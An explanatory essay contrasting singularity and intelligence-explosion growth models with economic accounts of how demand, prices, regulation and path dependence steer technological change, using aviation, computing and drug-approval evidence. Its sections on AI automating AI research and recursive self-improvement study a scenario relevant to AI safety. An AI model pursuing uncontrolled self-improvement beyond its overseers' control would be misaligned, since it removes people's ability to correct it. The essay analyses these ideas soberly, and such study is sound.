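# Path dependence, demand and regulation in the direction of technological change, compared with singularity models

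## What do the two accounts of technological progress claim?

Technological progress has a pace, which is how fast technology improves overall, and a direction, which is the set of fields, products and inputs that invention improves. Computing and passenger aviation illustrate the difference. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper on whether computers will set off runaway economic growth, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) found that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. He adds that chips may have improved more slowly towards the end of that period, but parallel machines, cloud computing and better software seem to have made up the difference.

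The arrival of the Boeing 707 in 1958 raised commercial air speeds from about 350 miles an hour to 590, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Boeing 707*, and they have stayed near that level since. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* lists specified cruising speeds for today's airliners of 480 to 510 knots (roughly 550 to 590 miles an hour), slightly below the 707's 525 knots. In that article, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela gives fuel as the main reason. A faster aircraft burns more of it per passenger-mile, especially with modern engines and their large front fans. The contrast with computing depends partly on the measure used, because airliners would probably show more progress if they were judged by fuel burned per passenger.

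In singularity models, computing is the typical case. Each advance in technology helps produce further advances, and a field that looks stuck today will move forward later. In the rival account, which comes mostly from economics and the history of technology, the airliner is an ordinary case. Inventors work where buyers, prices, rules and earlier choices make the work profitable. Where these do not favour greater speed, as with airliners, a field can stall for sixty years while another keeps advancing rapidly.

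### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed ever-accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

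*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the term popular. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that once such an intelligence drove progress, progress would be much faster and would produce still greater intelligences at shorter and shorter intervals. Without superhuman minds, he expected only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Good had thought that someone would probably build his machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

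*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) identifies at least nine meanings of "singularity". Many writers, including Vinge, combined several of them. Some meanings concern the limits of forecasting, such as Vinge's idea that nobody living before the singularity can picture what comes after it. The claims about growth can be reduced to three.

General acceleration is the claim that technology as a whole, and the economy and social life with it, advances exponentially or faster. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. This version does not depend on superhuman intelligence. The word "accelerate" can mislead, because exponential growth means growing by the same percentage every year. The long fall in computing costs, taken by itself, is very fast progress at a fairly steady rate.

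Good's intelligence explosion is a claim about the ability of machines. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes it from a general economic speed-up, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson as an example. In Hanson's model, computers run scanned copies of human brains, so anyone who can buy hardware can have more skilled labour. World output then doubles in months, but nobody in the model is cleverer than an existing human being. Good's thesis depends on a factor that Hanson left out, which is how much a given improvement in one machine improves the next. If this return is too small, the process dies out.

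In the mathematical sense, a singularity is infinite growth in finite time, where a curve passes every finite level before some fixed date. Sandberg found few people, if any, who considered this plausible as a forecast, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it will literally happen. People who write down such a curve usually mean that it fits well over a long period and that some limit takes effect before that date, so pointing out that infinity is impossible does not refute them. Ord also shows that growth rates can keep rising without producing this kind of curve. Suppose some measure of AI ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would eventually exceed any exponential curve but still be finite on every date.

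The term "intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is stricter than Good's wording. The paper's term "self-sustaining acceleration" is closer to what Good described. It occurs when AI systems can speed up AI progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware.

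### Four influences on direction

The rival account has no founding essay like Vinge's. It is a family of four mechanisms, and aviation can illustrate each of them.

Demand is the simplest of the three influences. Firms pay for research whose results they expect to sell, so a large market with unmet wants attracts more invention than a small market or one whose buyers are already satisfied. Economists call this demand-pull. If most passengers will pay little to arrive an hour sooner, few manufacturers will spend billions to save that hour. The same may be true of computing. A footnote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) suggests that buyers value the next tenfold improvement in computing less than the last, which would help to explain why large increases in computing power have had so little visible effect on growth statistics. The long-standing rival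 view, technology-push, holds that scientific and technical opportunity does more than demand to determine what people invent.

Relative prices affect which inputs engineers try to save. When fuel is expensive, engineers can sell designs that use less of it, even if passengers want the same journeys as before. This is part of Drela's explanation for why cruising speeds stopped rising.

Regulation and social resistance shape technological change by limiting which uses are permitted. A government can forbid a use, tax it or demand expensive proof of safety, and public hostility can sometimes have the same effect without a law. For instance, bans on supersonic flight over land closed routes on which a faster airliner might have earned back its cost.

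Path dependence means that the technology an industry uses depends on the order of past events. Two industries may face the same buyers, prices and rules today and still use different technologies because they began differently. Once an industry has fitted its airports, workshops and pilot training to one kind of aircraft, a new design has to be enough of an improvement to justify changing those too. In the extreme case, called lock-in, no airline would gain enough from switching alone to cover its costs, even if all the airlines would be better off switching together.

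Each of these mechanisms can operate without the others. Demand can steer research in an industry with little regulation and no path dependence. Lock-in can arise even when buyers' tastes and prices are stable. A ban can stop a product that customers want. The mechanisms can also conflict, as when a rise in fuel prices gives engineers a reason to abandon a design but the equipment built around it gives them a reason to keep it. Evidence for one mechanism is therefore not evidence for the others. Showing that markets guide medical research, for example, does not establish that early accidents shape the direction of technology.

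### Elasticity and the elasticity of substitution

Both accounts state their claims in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with other influences held fixed. If a 1% larger market leads to 0.5% more new products, the elasticity of invention with respect to market size is 0.5. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is ∂ log Y / ∂ log X, the slope of Y against X on logarithmic axes. If Y is X raised to a fixed power, the elasticity is that power. The demand-pull account requires the elasticity of invention with respect to market size to be well above zero, while runaway growth requires new technology to respond strongly enough to existing technology.

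The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one thing replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which people use them when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If firms then use 2% more computing per hour of labour, the elasticity is 2. If they use 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs or goods is above one, they are substitutes, and the one that gets cheaper gains so much use that its share of total spending rises. When it is below one, they are complements, and the one that gets cheaper takes a shrinking share even as people use more of it. Nordhaus therefore puts substitution at the centre of the dispute. Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information, and consumers, as he notes, need food as well as the output of their phones. If information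 is a poor substitute for everything else in both production and consumption, improvements in computers eventually stop mattering to economic growth, however fast they come. If it is a good substitute, growth rises, perhaps enormously. Unbounded growth requires good substitution in production, because easy substitution in consumption could at most raise the growth of consumption to the rate of the fastest-growing sector.

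### Where the predictions part

The two accounts differ most clearly on breadth. General acceleration implies that progress should be fast across all technologies, with the slower ones catching up. Vinge went further and expected developments that people had thought were a million years away to arrive within a century. The rival account predicts that progress will stay uneven, with rapid gains where the rewards are high and long plateaus elsewhere. Good assumed breadth by defining his machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so his argument gives no reason to expect that a machine that excels at some of them will come to excel at the others.

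If demand and relative prices direct invention, a lasting change in what buyers want or in what inputs cost should change what inventors produce. If regulation also directs it, a ban or a costly approval process can slow a technology, stop it or send the effort elsewhere. Vinge denied this for machine intelligence. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government feared the outcome, because each step brings such a large economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He took only technical obstacles seriously, such as the possibility that hardware stops improving because nobody can automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. But a competitive advantage is a reason to want a technology, so Vinge is claiming that demand is strong and widespread enough to defeat any prohibition. Whether he is right depends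 on evidence about demand and prohibitions.

Within the rival account, demand and prices have different implications from path dependence for whether early choices can be reversed. If demand and prices alone set the direction of research, a change would be easy to undo. If fuel became cheap again, for example, some research should shift back toward speed. Path dependence implies that the old choice will persist after the reasons for it have gone. Singularity writers tend to think that early choices matter little to whether the singularity occurs. Vinge saw the number of possible routes as another reason for confidence that it would, since a failure on one would leave the others open. But he thought early choices could affect how it turns out. He wrote that people are the initiators and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, and he compared this to the way a small disturbance can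 start an avalanche. He admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

Some versions of the two accounts are compatible, because progress can be explosive and narrow at once. Cunningham and colleagues model the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. They separate the narrow capabilities that help improve those algorithms from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Better algorithms raise the narrow capabilities, which produce better algorithms, and this loop can accelerate on its own. In the model, whether it accelerates does not depend on broad capabilities, so the economy might grow much as before while algorithmic progress sped up.

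Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering measurement. The average time a system runs before it makes a mistake on some kind of task can go to infinity on a particular date, but this means only that the system has become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Even with unlimited computing power, it may still be poor at work that is hard to score cleanly. Cunningham and colleagues concede that their sharp distinction between narrow and broad is a strong simplification, and that progress on tasks with easily checked answers could eventually spill over to other tasks.

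Other versions of the two accounts contradict each other. Progress cannot accelerate in every field if some fields plateau for generations. And if Vinge is right that no law or custom can hold back machine intelligence, the technology that matters most to him, then regulation does not have the power over it described in the other account.

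## How do singularity models arrive at runaway growth?

Some singularity models take a historical series that covers centuries or more and has been speeding up, and project it forward. Others describe how research discoveries add to the capacity for further discovery, and derive the conditions under which growth keeps rising.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out his "law of accelerating returns" in a 2001 essay and in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the products of each stage to create the next, so the stages get shorter. Any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid middle and a plateau. When one technology nears its plateau, another takes over, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors, so progress across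 the whole chain stays exponential. Kurzweil added that success attracts money, which slowly raises the rate of exponential growth.

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade, so the first ten years count as 20 years of progress, the next ten as 40, and so on. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicted that by 2029 an AI would be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 merging with machines would increase human intelligence a billionfold. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his forecasts at 86%, though some independent estimates are much lower.

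The evidence for computing is good because researchers can measure the cost of a calculation. For technology in general, Kurzweil relied on a chart of milestones that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. On logarithmic axes the points fall close to a straight line, which seems to show that the gaps between events get shorter toward the present.

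People divide the recent past more finely than the distant past. The chart counts the Cambrian explosion, in which most of the main animal groups appeared over millions of years, as one event, and the personal computer as another. Someone who recalls one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10 will find gaps of 900 and 90 years, so events will seem to accelerate. A chart-maker in 1900 with the same habits would have found events crowding towards 1900. Kurzweil replied by plotting fifteen lists compiled by different people, which shows that he did not pick the events to fit his argument. But the compilers all looked back from about the same date, and probably shared the same bias.

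In computing, a new technology took over each time an old one reached its limits, but the law does not explain why a successor will always be ready. Jets took over from propellers in aviation, and nothing faster has since replaced the subsonic jet.

### Hyperbolic curves

World population data do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to these data, roughly of the form N = C/(T − t), where N is population, t is the year, and C and T are constants. N goes to infinity as t approaches T, which they put at Friday 13 November 2026.

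On such a curve, each doubling takes half the time remaining before T. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, lists the dates at which world population doubled. The last column below shows how long each doubling would have taken on this curve if T were 2026.

| Year | World population | Years until it doubled | Years on the hyperbola |
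|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million | 1,100 | 1,013 |
| 1100 | 400 million | 660 | 463 |
| 1760 | 800 million | 140 | 133 |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 60 | 63 |
| 1960 | 3.2 billion | 40 | 33 |
| 2000 | 6.4 billion | not yet | 13 |

The model fits world population closely from 1760 to 1960 but not afterwards. It predicts 12.8 billion people for 2013, when the actual figure was a little over 7 billion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He uses the case to warn that a period of sharply accelerating growth can end in a fairly modest total.

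The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for the hyperbola in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. In a world where the food supply limits population, better techniques support more people, who then have more ideas. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, which produces a hyperbola. This feedback stopped in the twentieth century because richer parents began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people.

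In 2020 David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a similar curve to world economic output since 10,000 BCE, allowing for random shocks. His median date for infinite output was 2047. He took this as a sign that the system is unstable and did not expect output to actually become infinite. Since about 1970, output has grown more slowly than his curve would suggest.

Nobody counted populations for most of the period these curves cover, so the early figures are reconstructions, and scholars have often filled the gaps between them by assuming steady growth. Estimates of early output are even less reliable, because many are a guessed population multiplied by a guessed income close to subsistence. A hyperbola in output before 1800 therefore largely repeats the hyperbola in population. With so few reliable points, the same history also fits a series of separate exponential phases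 for foraging, farming and industry. Robin Hanson interpreted it this way, with the growth rate jumping twice and no smooth curve to extrapolate.

One of Kremer's tests doesn't rely on the old time series. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. By 1500 the larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology, as his model predicts. This is better evidence than the time series for the link between people and ideas, although it rests on a handful of regions. That link may also explain why AI revived interest in the subject. If output can buy machines that do research, it can once again increase the number of researchers, however many children people have.

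### Infinity in finite time

The mathematics of runaway growth needs only one equation. Let A be the level of technology, A0 its level today and g0 its growth rate today. Suppose the growth rate rises with technology:

growth rate = g0 × (A/A0)^e

The exponent e is the elasticity of the growth rate with respect to technology. If e is 0.5, a 1% better technology grows about 0.5% faster, so that 3% a year becomes 3.015%. Solving the equation for A at time t gives

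A = A0 / (1 − e × g0 × t)^(1/e)

The denominator reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, when t = 1/(e × g0). With e = 0.5 and initial growth of 3% a year, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. With initial growth of 50% a year, it takes 4 years.

An infinite number of doublings fits into 67 years because each takes about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes 19.5 years, the next 13.8, the next 9.8, and the whole series adds up to 67. Growth looks unremarkable for most of that time. Technology is ten times its starting level after 46 years and a hundred times after 60, when the growth rate reaches 30% a year. The economist Wim Naudé calls growth "explosive" when world output grows at that rate or faster, and he concludes that this is not imminent.

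Growth runs away only if e is above zero. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and the curve is an ordinary exponential. If e is below zero, growth slows as technology improves. Kremer's population model has e = 1.

### Why research normally slows down

In the most widely used growth models, e is below zero when people do the research and their number is fixed. In the standard version, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, S researchers add S × A^φ of new technology each year, where A is the existing level of technology. The exponent φ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the next discovery. Technology therefore grows at the rate S/A^(1−φ), so if φ is below one and the number of researchers is fixed, growth keeps slowing. Steady growth requires more and more researchers. If their number grows at rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1−φ).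 With φ = 0.5, for example, 1% more researchers each year sustains 2% growth in technology.

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors (2020), who found, as Thorstad reports, that it fell eighteenfold in semiconductors between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued to hold because firms kept adding money and people. Thorstad gives similar figures for other fields. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

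These figures track one product at a time, so they may not show how research productivity changes across the economy. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on growth theory, describes a possibility raised by Philippe Aghion and others in 2025: when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs replace it with a new one that still has room for improvement. Research productivity could then fall for every product without falling across the economy. Whether this happens depends on how freely researchers move between fields, which a simple model of A leaves out.

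### What automation changes

Aghion, Jones and Jones replace the researchers with machines in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter first circulated in 2017. New technology becomes K × A^φ, where K is the stock of machines. Population grows at its own pace, but better technology raises output, which the economy can use to buy more machines. If K grew in step with A, new technology would be proportional to A^(1+φ) and the exponent e would equal φ. In the full model K lags behind A, which delays the date at which technology becomes infinite but doesn't remove it.

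Automation therefore lowers the value of φ needed for runaway growth. With a fixed number of human researchers, φ has to be above one, so that each discovery makes the next much easier. With machine researchers, φ only has to be above zero, because the growing supply of researchers outweighs the diminishing returns that remain.

Whether φ is above zero is uncertain. Aghion and colleagues accept that innovation may be getting harder on average, which suggests a low value. One possible cause is that each new researcher has more knowledge to master, and an AI might escape that burden by absorbing far more than a person can. Another is that researchers find the easy ideas first. Automation would not help with this, because it would not change which ideas are left to find.

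Full automation is not always necessary in their framework. Let α be the share of tasks in producing goods that machines perform, β the share of research tasks, and σ the elasticity of output with respect to technology. If machines and people substitute for each other with an elasticity of exactly one, growth becomes infinite in finite time when

σ × β / ((1 − α) × (1 − φ)) > 1

If α is 0.3, σ is 1 and φ is 0.5, machines have to perform more than 35% of research tasks to meet the condition. If φ is −1 instead, the required share is 140%, so even fully automating research is not enough unless machines also take over more of ordinary production. Jones's annotated copy of the chapter marks one step of the published proof as wrong but points to a correct proof by the economist Philip Trammell, so the condition still holds.

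The second example fits a broader finding by Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed models in which AI automates essentially all work. In these models, automating production, so that machines build more machines, is enough to raise the growth rate dramatically. Automating research speeds this up but may not be enough on its own. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, any essential task left to people prevents runaway growth.

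### Research sectors that help one another

A model with a single technology level, A, leaves out how fields depend on each other. For example, better chips help software researchers run experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat technology as a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. They identify two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in others, and some of the benefit returns to the first sector. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

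Two sectors can produce runaway growth together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software adds enough research effort to improve software by a further 0.7%. That is too little to sustain acceleration, because each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Suppose the same is true of chips, but a 1% improvement in either sector also improves the other by 0.4%. If both improve by 1%, each then gains 0.7% from its own improvement and 0.4% from the other's, for a total of 1.1%, and the rounds grow. The effects have to run both ways. If better chips improve software but better software does not improve chips, the improvements in both eventually die out.

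Davidson and colleagues calibrate what they describe as a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, combined with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years in the simulation. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so the pace of automation is one of the most important assumptions.

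In the one-equation formula, a singularity six years away requires e × g0 to be about 0.17. For the world economy, which grows at 3% a year, e would have to be between 5 and 6, far higher than anyone proposes, but for something that already doubles every year, an e of about a quarter is enough. A short timescale therefore depends heavily on starting from the growth rate of AI software and assuming that enough of its progress reaches other sectors.

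The returns to research matter just as much. Forethought summarises them as r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, e = 1 − 1/r, so the example of e = 0.5 corresponds to r = 2.

Researchers estimate r from past human progress. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the effort spent on improving them, returns have been strong enough for the loop to accelerate once better algorithms supply that effort. The estimates collected by Forethought vary widely by field: about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 3.5 for problem solvers. For AI software as a whole, the note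 cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

That range covers almost every possible outcome. Starting from growth of 50% a year, the curve reaches infinity in just under 3 years if r is 3.6 and in 12 years if r is 1.2. If r is 0.4, it never does, because growth slows from the beginning. Forethought gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration. The chance rises to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology, and about 90% if AI and robots build the chips as well. These estimates are Forethought's judgements and leave out regulation and cultural resistance. Forethought also expects r to fall below one eventually, as the technology approaches physical limits, which turns every such curve into an S-curve.

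*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) questions whether r measures the right thing. In the standard model, better software means more automated researchers of the same quality. The paper objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its alternative model separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Past gains in efficiency are weak evidence of how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks.

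Experiments also need computing power, and training needs data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) treats shortages of either as something that could slow software progress. Cunningham and colleagues also model how rising output could fund more of both.

### Thorstad's objection and the modellers' reply

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that defenders of such an extraordinary claim need very strong evidence. He also gives other reasons for doubt: ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold up a whole process, resources and physical laws limit improvement, and large increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in what computers can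 do.

Thorstad then finds the positive arguments weak. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionately more intelligent machine. His evidence was that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will hold up through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

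Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who held that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the difficulty of improvement. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom describes several plausible improvements, such as training a system on a larger library, but Thorstad finds no reason to think they would stay easy for long enough.

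These objections vary in strength. Diminishing returns cannot settle the question, because the growth models already include them, and Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders do too. The outcome depends on whether diminishing returns are stronger than the feedback. Thorstad's evidence on performance also depends on the scale used to measure it. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic by design. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The objection about sustained growth is harder to answer, because estimates of r come from modest stretches of human research, and a singularity requires r to stay above one across improvements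 far larger than any in the data.

Tom Davidson and a co-author reply to this kind of criticism in *rebooting the singularity*. They separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. They offer a mathematical model and evidence on machine-learning progress to support the strong version. Thorstad complains that people retreat to weaker versions when challenged, according to the notes for Into AI Safety's podcast interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. But a weaker claim can still matter. With e = 0.5 and initial growth of 50% a year, technology improves tenfold in 2.7 years, which would be a great upheaval even if growth then stopped.

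In the discussion under the announcement of *rebooting the singularity*, one reader questioned a further assumption, that doubling effective computing power doubles research effort. The reader objected that AI systems run in parallel are identical clones, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas, training and background. The co-author replied that a firm hiring more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, while each copy of an imaginary engineer called Ava is as good as the first and can learn new things. The reader accepted this for the first few copies but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would share her blind spots and suffer from groupthink. The same reader corrected the interval for r in linear programming, which should have run from 0.82 to 2.42. So even in this narrow and well-measured field, the data do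 not show whether research returns are high enough for acceleration.

### Who chooses the direction of research?

In the one-equation model, nobody chooses which technologies to improve, because technology is a single number, A, and research raises all of it at once. In one of their examples, Aghion and colleagues split A into one level of technology for cognitive tasks and another for physical tasks. An AI that improves itself sends the cognitive level to infinity. A second equation makes progress on physical tasks depend on the cognitive level, so the physical level goes to infinity too. The explosion spreads to physical tasks only because of this second equation, and they warn that it may be wrong. If physical law limits what machines can do with matter and energy, the physical level stops at that limit however clever the AI becomes.

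The network model allows for uneven progress, since each sector has its own research and its own degree of automation. But the main simulation assumes those degrees from the start, at 100% for software research and 5% elsewhere. It shows what follows if firms automate that much, but not whether firms in the other sectors would find the automation worth paying for.

Spending follows fixed rules too. Aghion and colleagues assume that the economy invests a constant share of its output and spreads its machines evenly over the automated tasks. Forethought illustrates acceleration with a constant share of output reinvested in the process. These simplifications are reasonable for a question about pace, but they mean that an industry never cuts its research budget because customers are satisfied, and that investors never move their money to a more profitable field.

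Aghion and his co-authors do consider such choices outside their main examples. They describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which researchers can either automate an existing task or invent a new one for people to do, and they say that economists do not yet know enough to specify how research effort turns into automation. In an appendix, they examine how runaway progress would affect the incentive to invent. Each innovation in that model takes two steps, one that machines can perform and one that requires human research, and each new product displaces the last. As the machines speed up, an inventor has less time to profit before the next product arrives. In the limit, innovations follow one another without a pause, so human research earns nothing, firms stop paying for it, and growth tapers off.

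## Does demand decide what gets invented?

Economists who study how inventors choose between fields usually start with John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he suggested that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, this encourages inventions that use less of it. If wages rise faster than the cost of machinery, for example, inventors should look for ways to save labour. Economists later called this induced innovation.

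W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to cut its total costs and does not care which input the saving comes from. A pound saved on wages is worth no more than a pound saved on fuel, even just after a pay rise. Hicks had not explained what an inventor would earn from one kind of invention compared with another.

Jacob Schmookler looked at markets instead of input prices. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), he compared American patents with sales and investment, industry by industry. Patents on railway equipment, for instance, rose and fell with investment in railways, usually after a short lag. He titled two chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". In another of his examples, inventors kept patenting improvements to the horseshoe throughout the late 19th century and showed no sign of running out of ideas, but they stopped when engines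 replaced horses.

Schmookler argued that sales mostly drove invention. But a good invention also increases sales, so a correlation between the two cannot show which caused the other.

### The price effect and the market-size effect

Daron Acemoglu brought prices and market size together in papers of 1998 and 2002, which founded the modern theory of directed technical change. His MIT lecture notes, *Directed Technological Change* (2014), work through the standard model. The economy has H skilled and L unskilled workers, who make different goods with different machines. Research firms choose which kind of machine to invent, and they hold a permanent patent on each one. The value of a new machine for skilled workers, relative to one for unskilled workers, is

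V_H / V_L = (p_H / p_L)^(1/β) × (H / L)

Here p_H and p_L are the prices of the goods that each group makes, and β is labour's share of the cost of making them. The first term is the price effect. A machine earns more if it helps to make an expensive good, which favours scarce workers, because the goods they make are expensive. The second term is the market-size effect. A machine also earns more if more people can use it, which favours plentiful workers. The two effects therefore work against each other. Hicks had described something like the price effect, and Schmookler the market-size effect.

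In the long run, both kinds of research have to pay equally well, or firms would do only one of them. This condition gives the formula for relative technology:

N_H / N_L = η^σ × γ^ε × (H / L)^(σ−1)

N_H and N_L are the numbers of machine types invented for skilled and unskilled workers. η measures how much more productive research on skilled workers' machines is, and γ measures how heavily the economy relies on the goods those workers make. The elasticity of substitution is ε between the two goods and σ between the two groups of workers. An increase in skilled workers leads to relatively more machine types for them if σ is above one, because the market-size effect is then stronger than the price effect, and to relatively fewer if σ is below one.

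Suppose η and γ both equal 1, and skilled and unskilled workers start out equal in number and wages. The number of skilled workers then doubles, while the number of unskilled workers stays the same. The table gives the results for three values of σ, with every ratio starting at 1.

| σ | Skilled machines relative to unskilled | Relative skilled wage with the old machines | Relative skilled wage after new research |
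|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 2.83 | 0.76 | 1.41 |

With σ at 1.5, the extra skilled workers would lower their relative wage by 37% if technology did not change. Firms respond by inventing more machines for them, so the wage falls by only 29%. With σ at 2.5, this response leaves skilled workers earning 41% more than unskilled ones, even though there are twice as many of them. Research helps the larger group even when σ is 0.5. The two goods are then poor substitutes, so more machines for skilled workers would create an oversupply of what they make, and they gain from having fewer.

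Acemoglu uses the model to explain why American graduates' earnings advantage has grown over the past sixty years even though there are many more graduates. It may also explain why earlier inventions, such as interchangeable parts in gun-making, often replaced skilled craftsmen, because factories of the time had a large supply of unskilled workers. But a larger supply of graduates raises their relative pay only if σ is above 2, and a well-known estimate by Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy (1992) put it at about 1.4. Acemoglu's 2002 paper lowers the threshold by assuming that past research in a field makes further research there easier. Without that assumption, the model can explain why the growing supply of graduates did not reduce their relative pay more, but not why their relative pay rose.

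In this model, demand can keep one field permanently ahead of another, but it cannot make one field advance forever while the other stands still. If one kind of machine falls behind the ratio in the formula, all research goes into it until it catches up, and then both kinds improve at the same rate. A plateau like the airliner's therefore needs a further cause, such as satisfied buyers, a physical limit, a ban or the effect of earlier choices. The economy ends up in the same place wherever it starts, because the standard model leaves out any advantage that a field gains from its own past research.

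### New drugs for an ageing population

A good test of demand-pull needs a change in demand that inventors did not cause. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found one in the American baby boom. Different age groups use different drugs. For example, people in their twenties use the most contraceptives, and people in their fifties use the most hormone treatments for the menopause. As the baby boomers aged, the market for young people's drugs shrank relative to the market for drugs used in middle age.

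Acemoglu and Linn divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used surveys from 1996 to 1998 to find what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They kept these shares fixed and applied them to each age group's total income in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000. This "potential market" could grow because an age group became larger or richer, but not because a good new drug had attracted more users. They compared it with the drugs that the American regulator approved, which included 2,203 non-generic drugs, 442 of them with a new active ingredient.

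Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more non-generic drugs. For drugs with new active ingredients, the increase was 3.5%, or nearly 6% when they used the size of the market five years later. Since a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop, firms seem to have planned for demographic changes 10 to 20 years ahead.

A fourfold response seems too large, and much of it comes from how the market was measured. Records of doctors' visits between 1980 and 2000 show that actual drug use in a category rose by about 4% for every 1% increase in its potential market. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual use. Even this may overstate the effect of demand, because some of the extra use may have come from the new drugs themselves.

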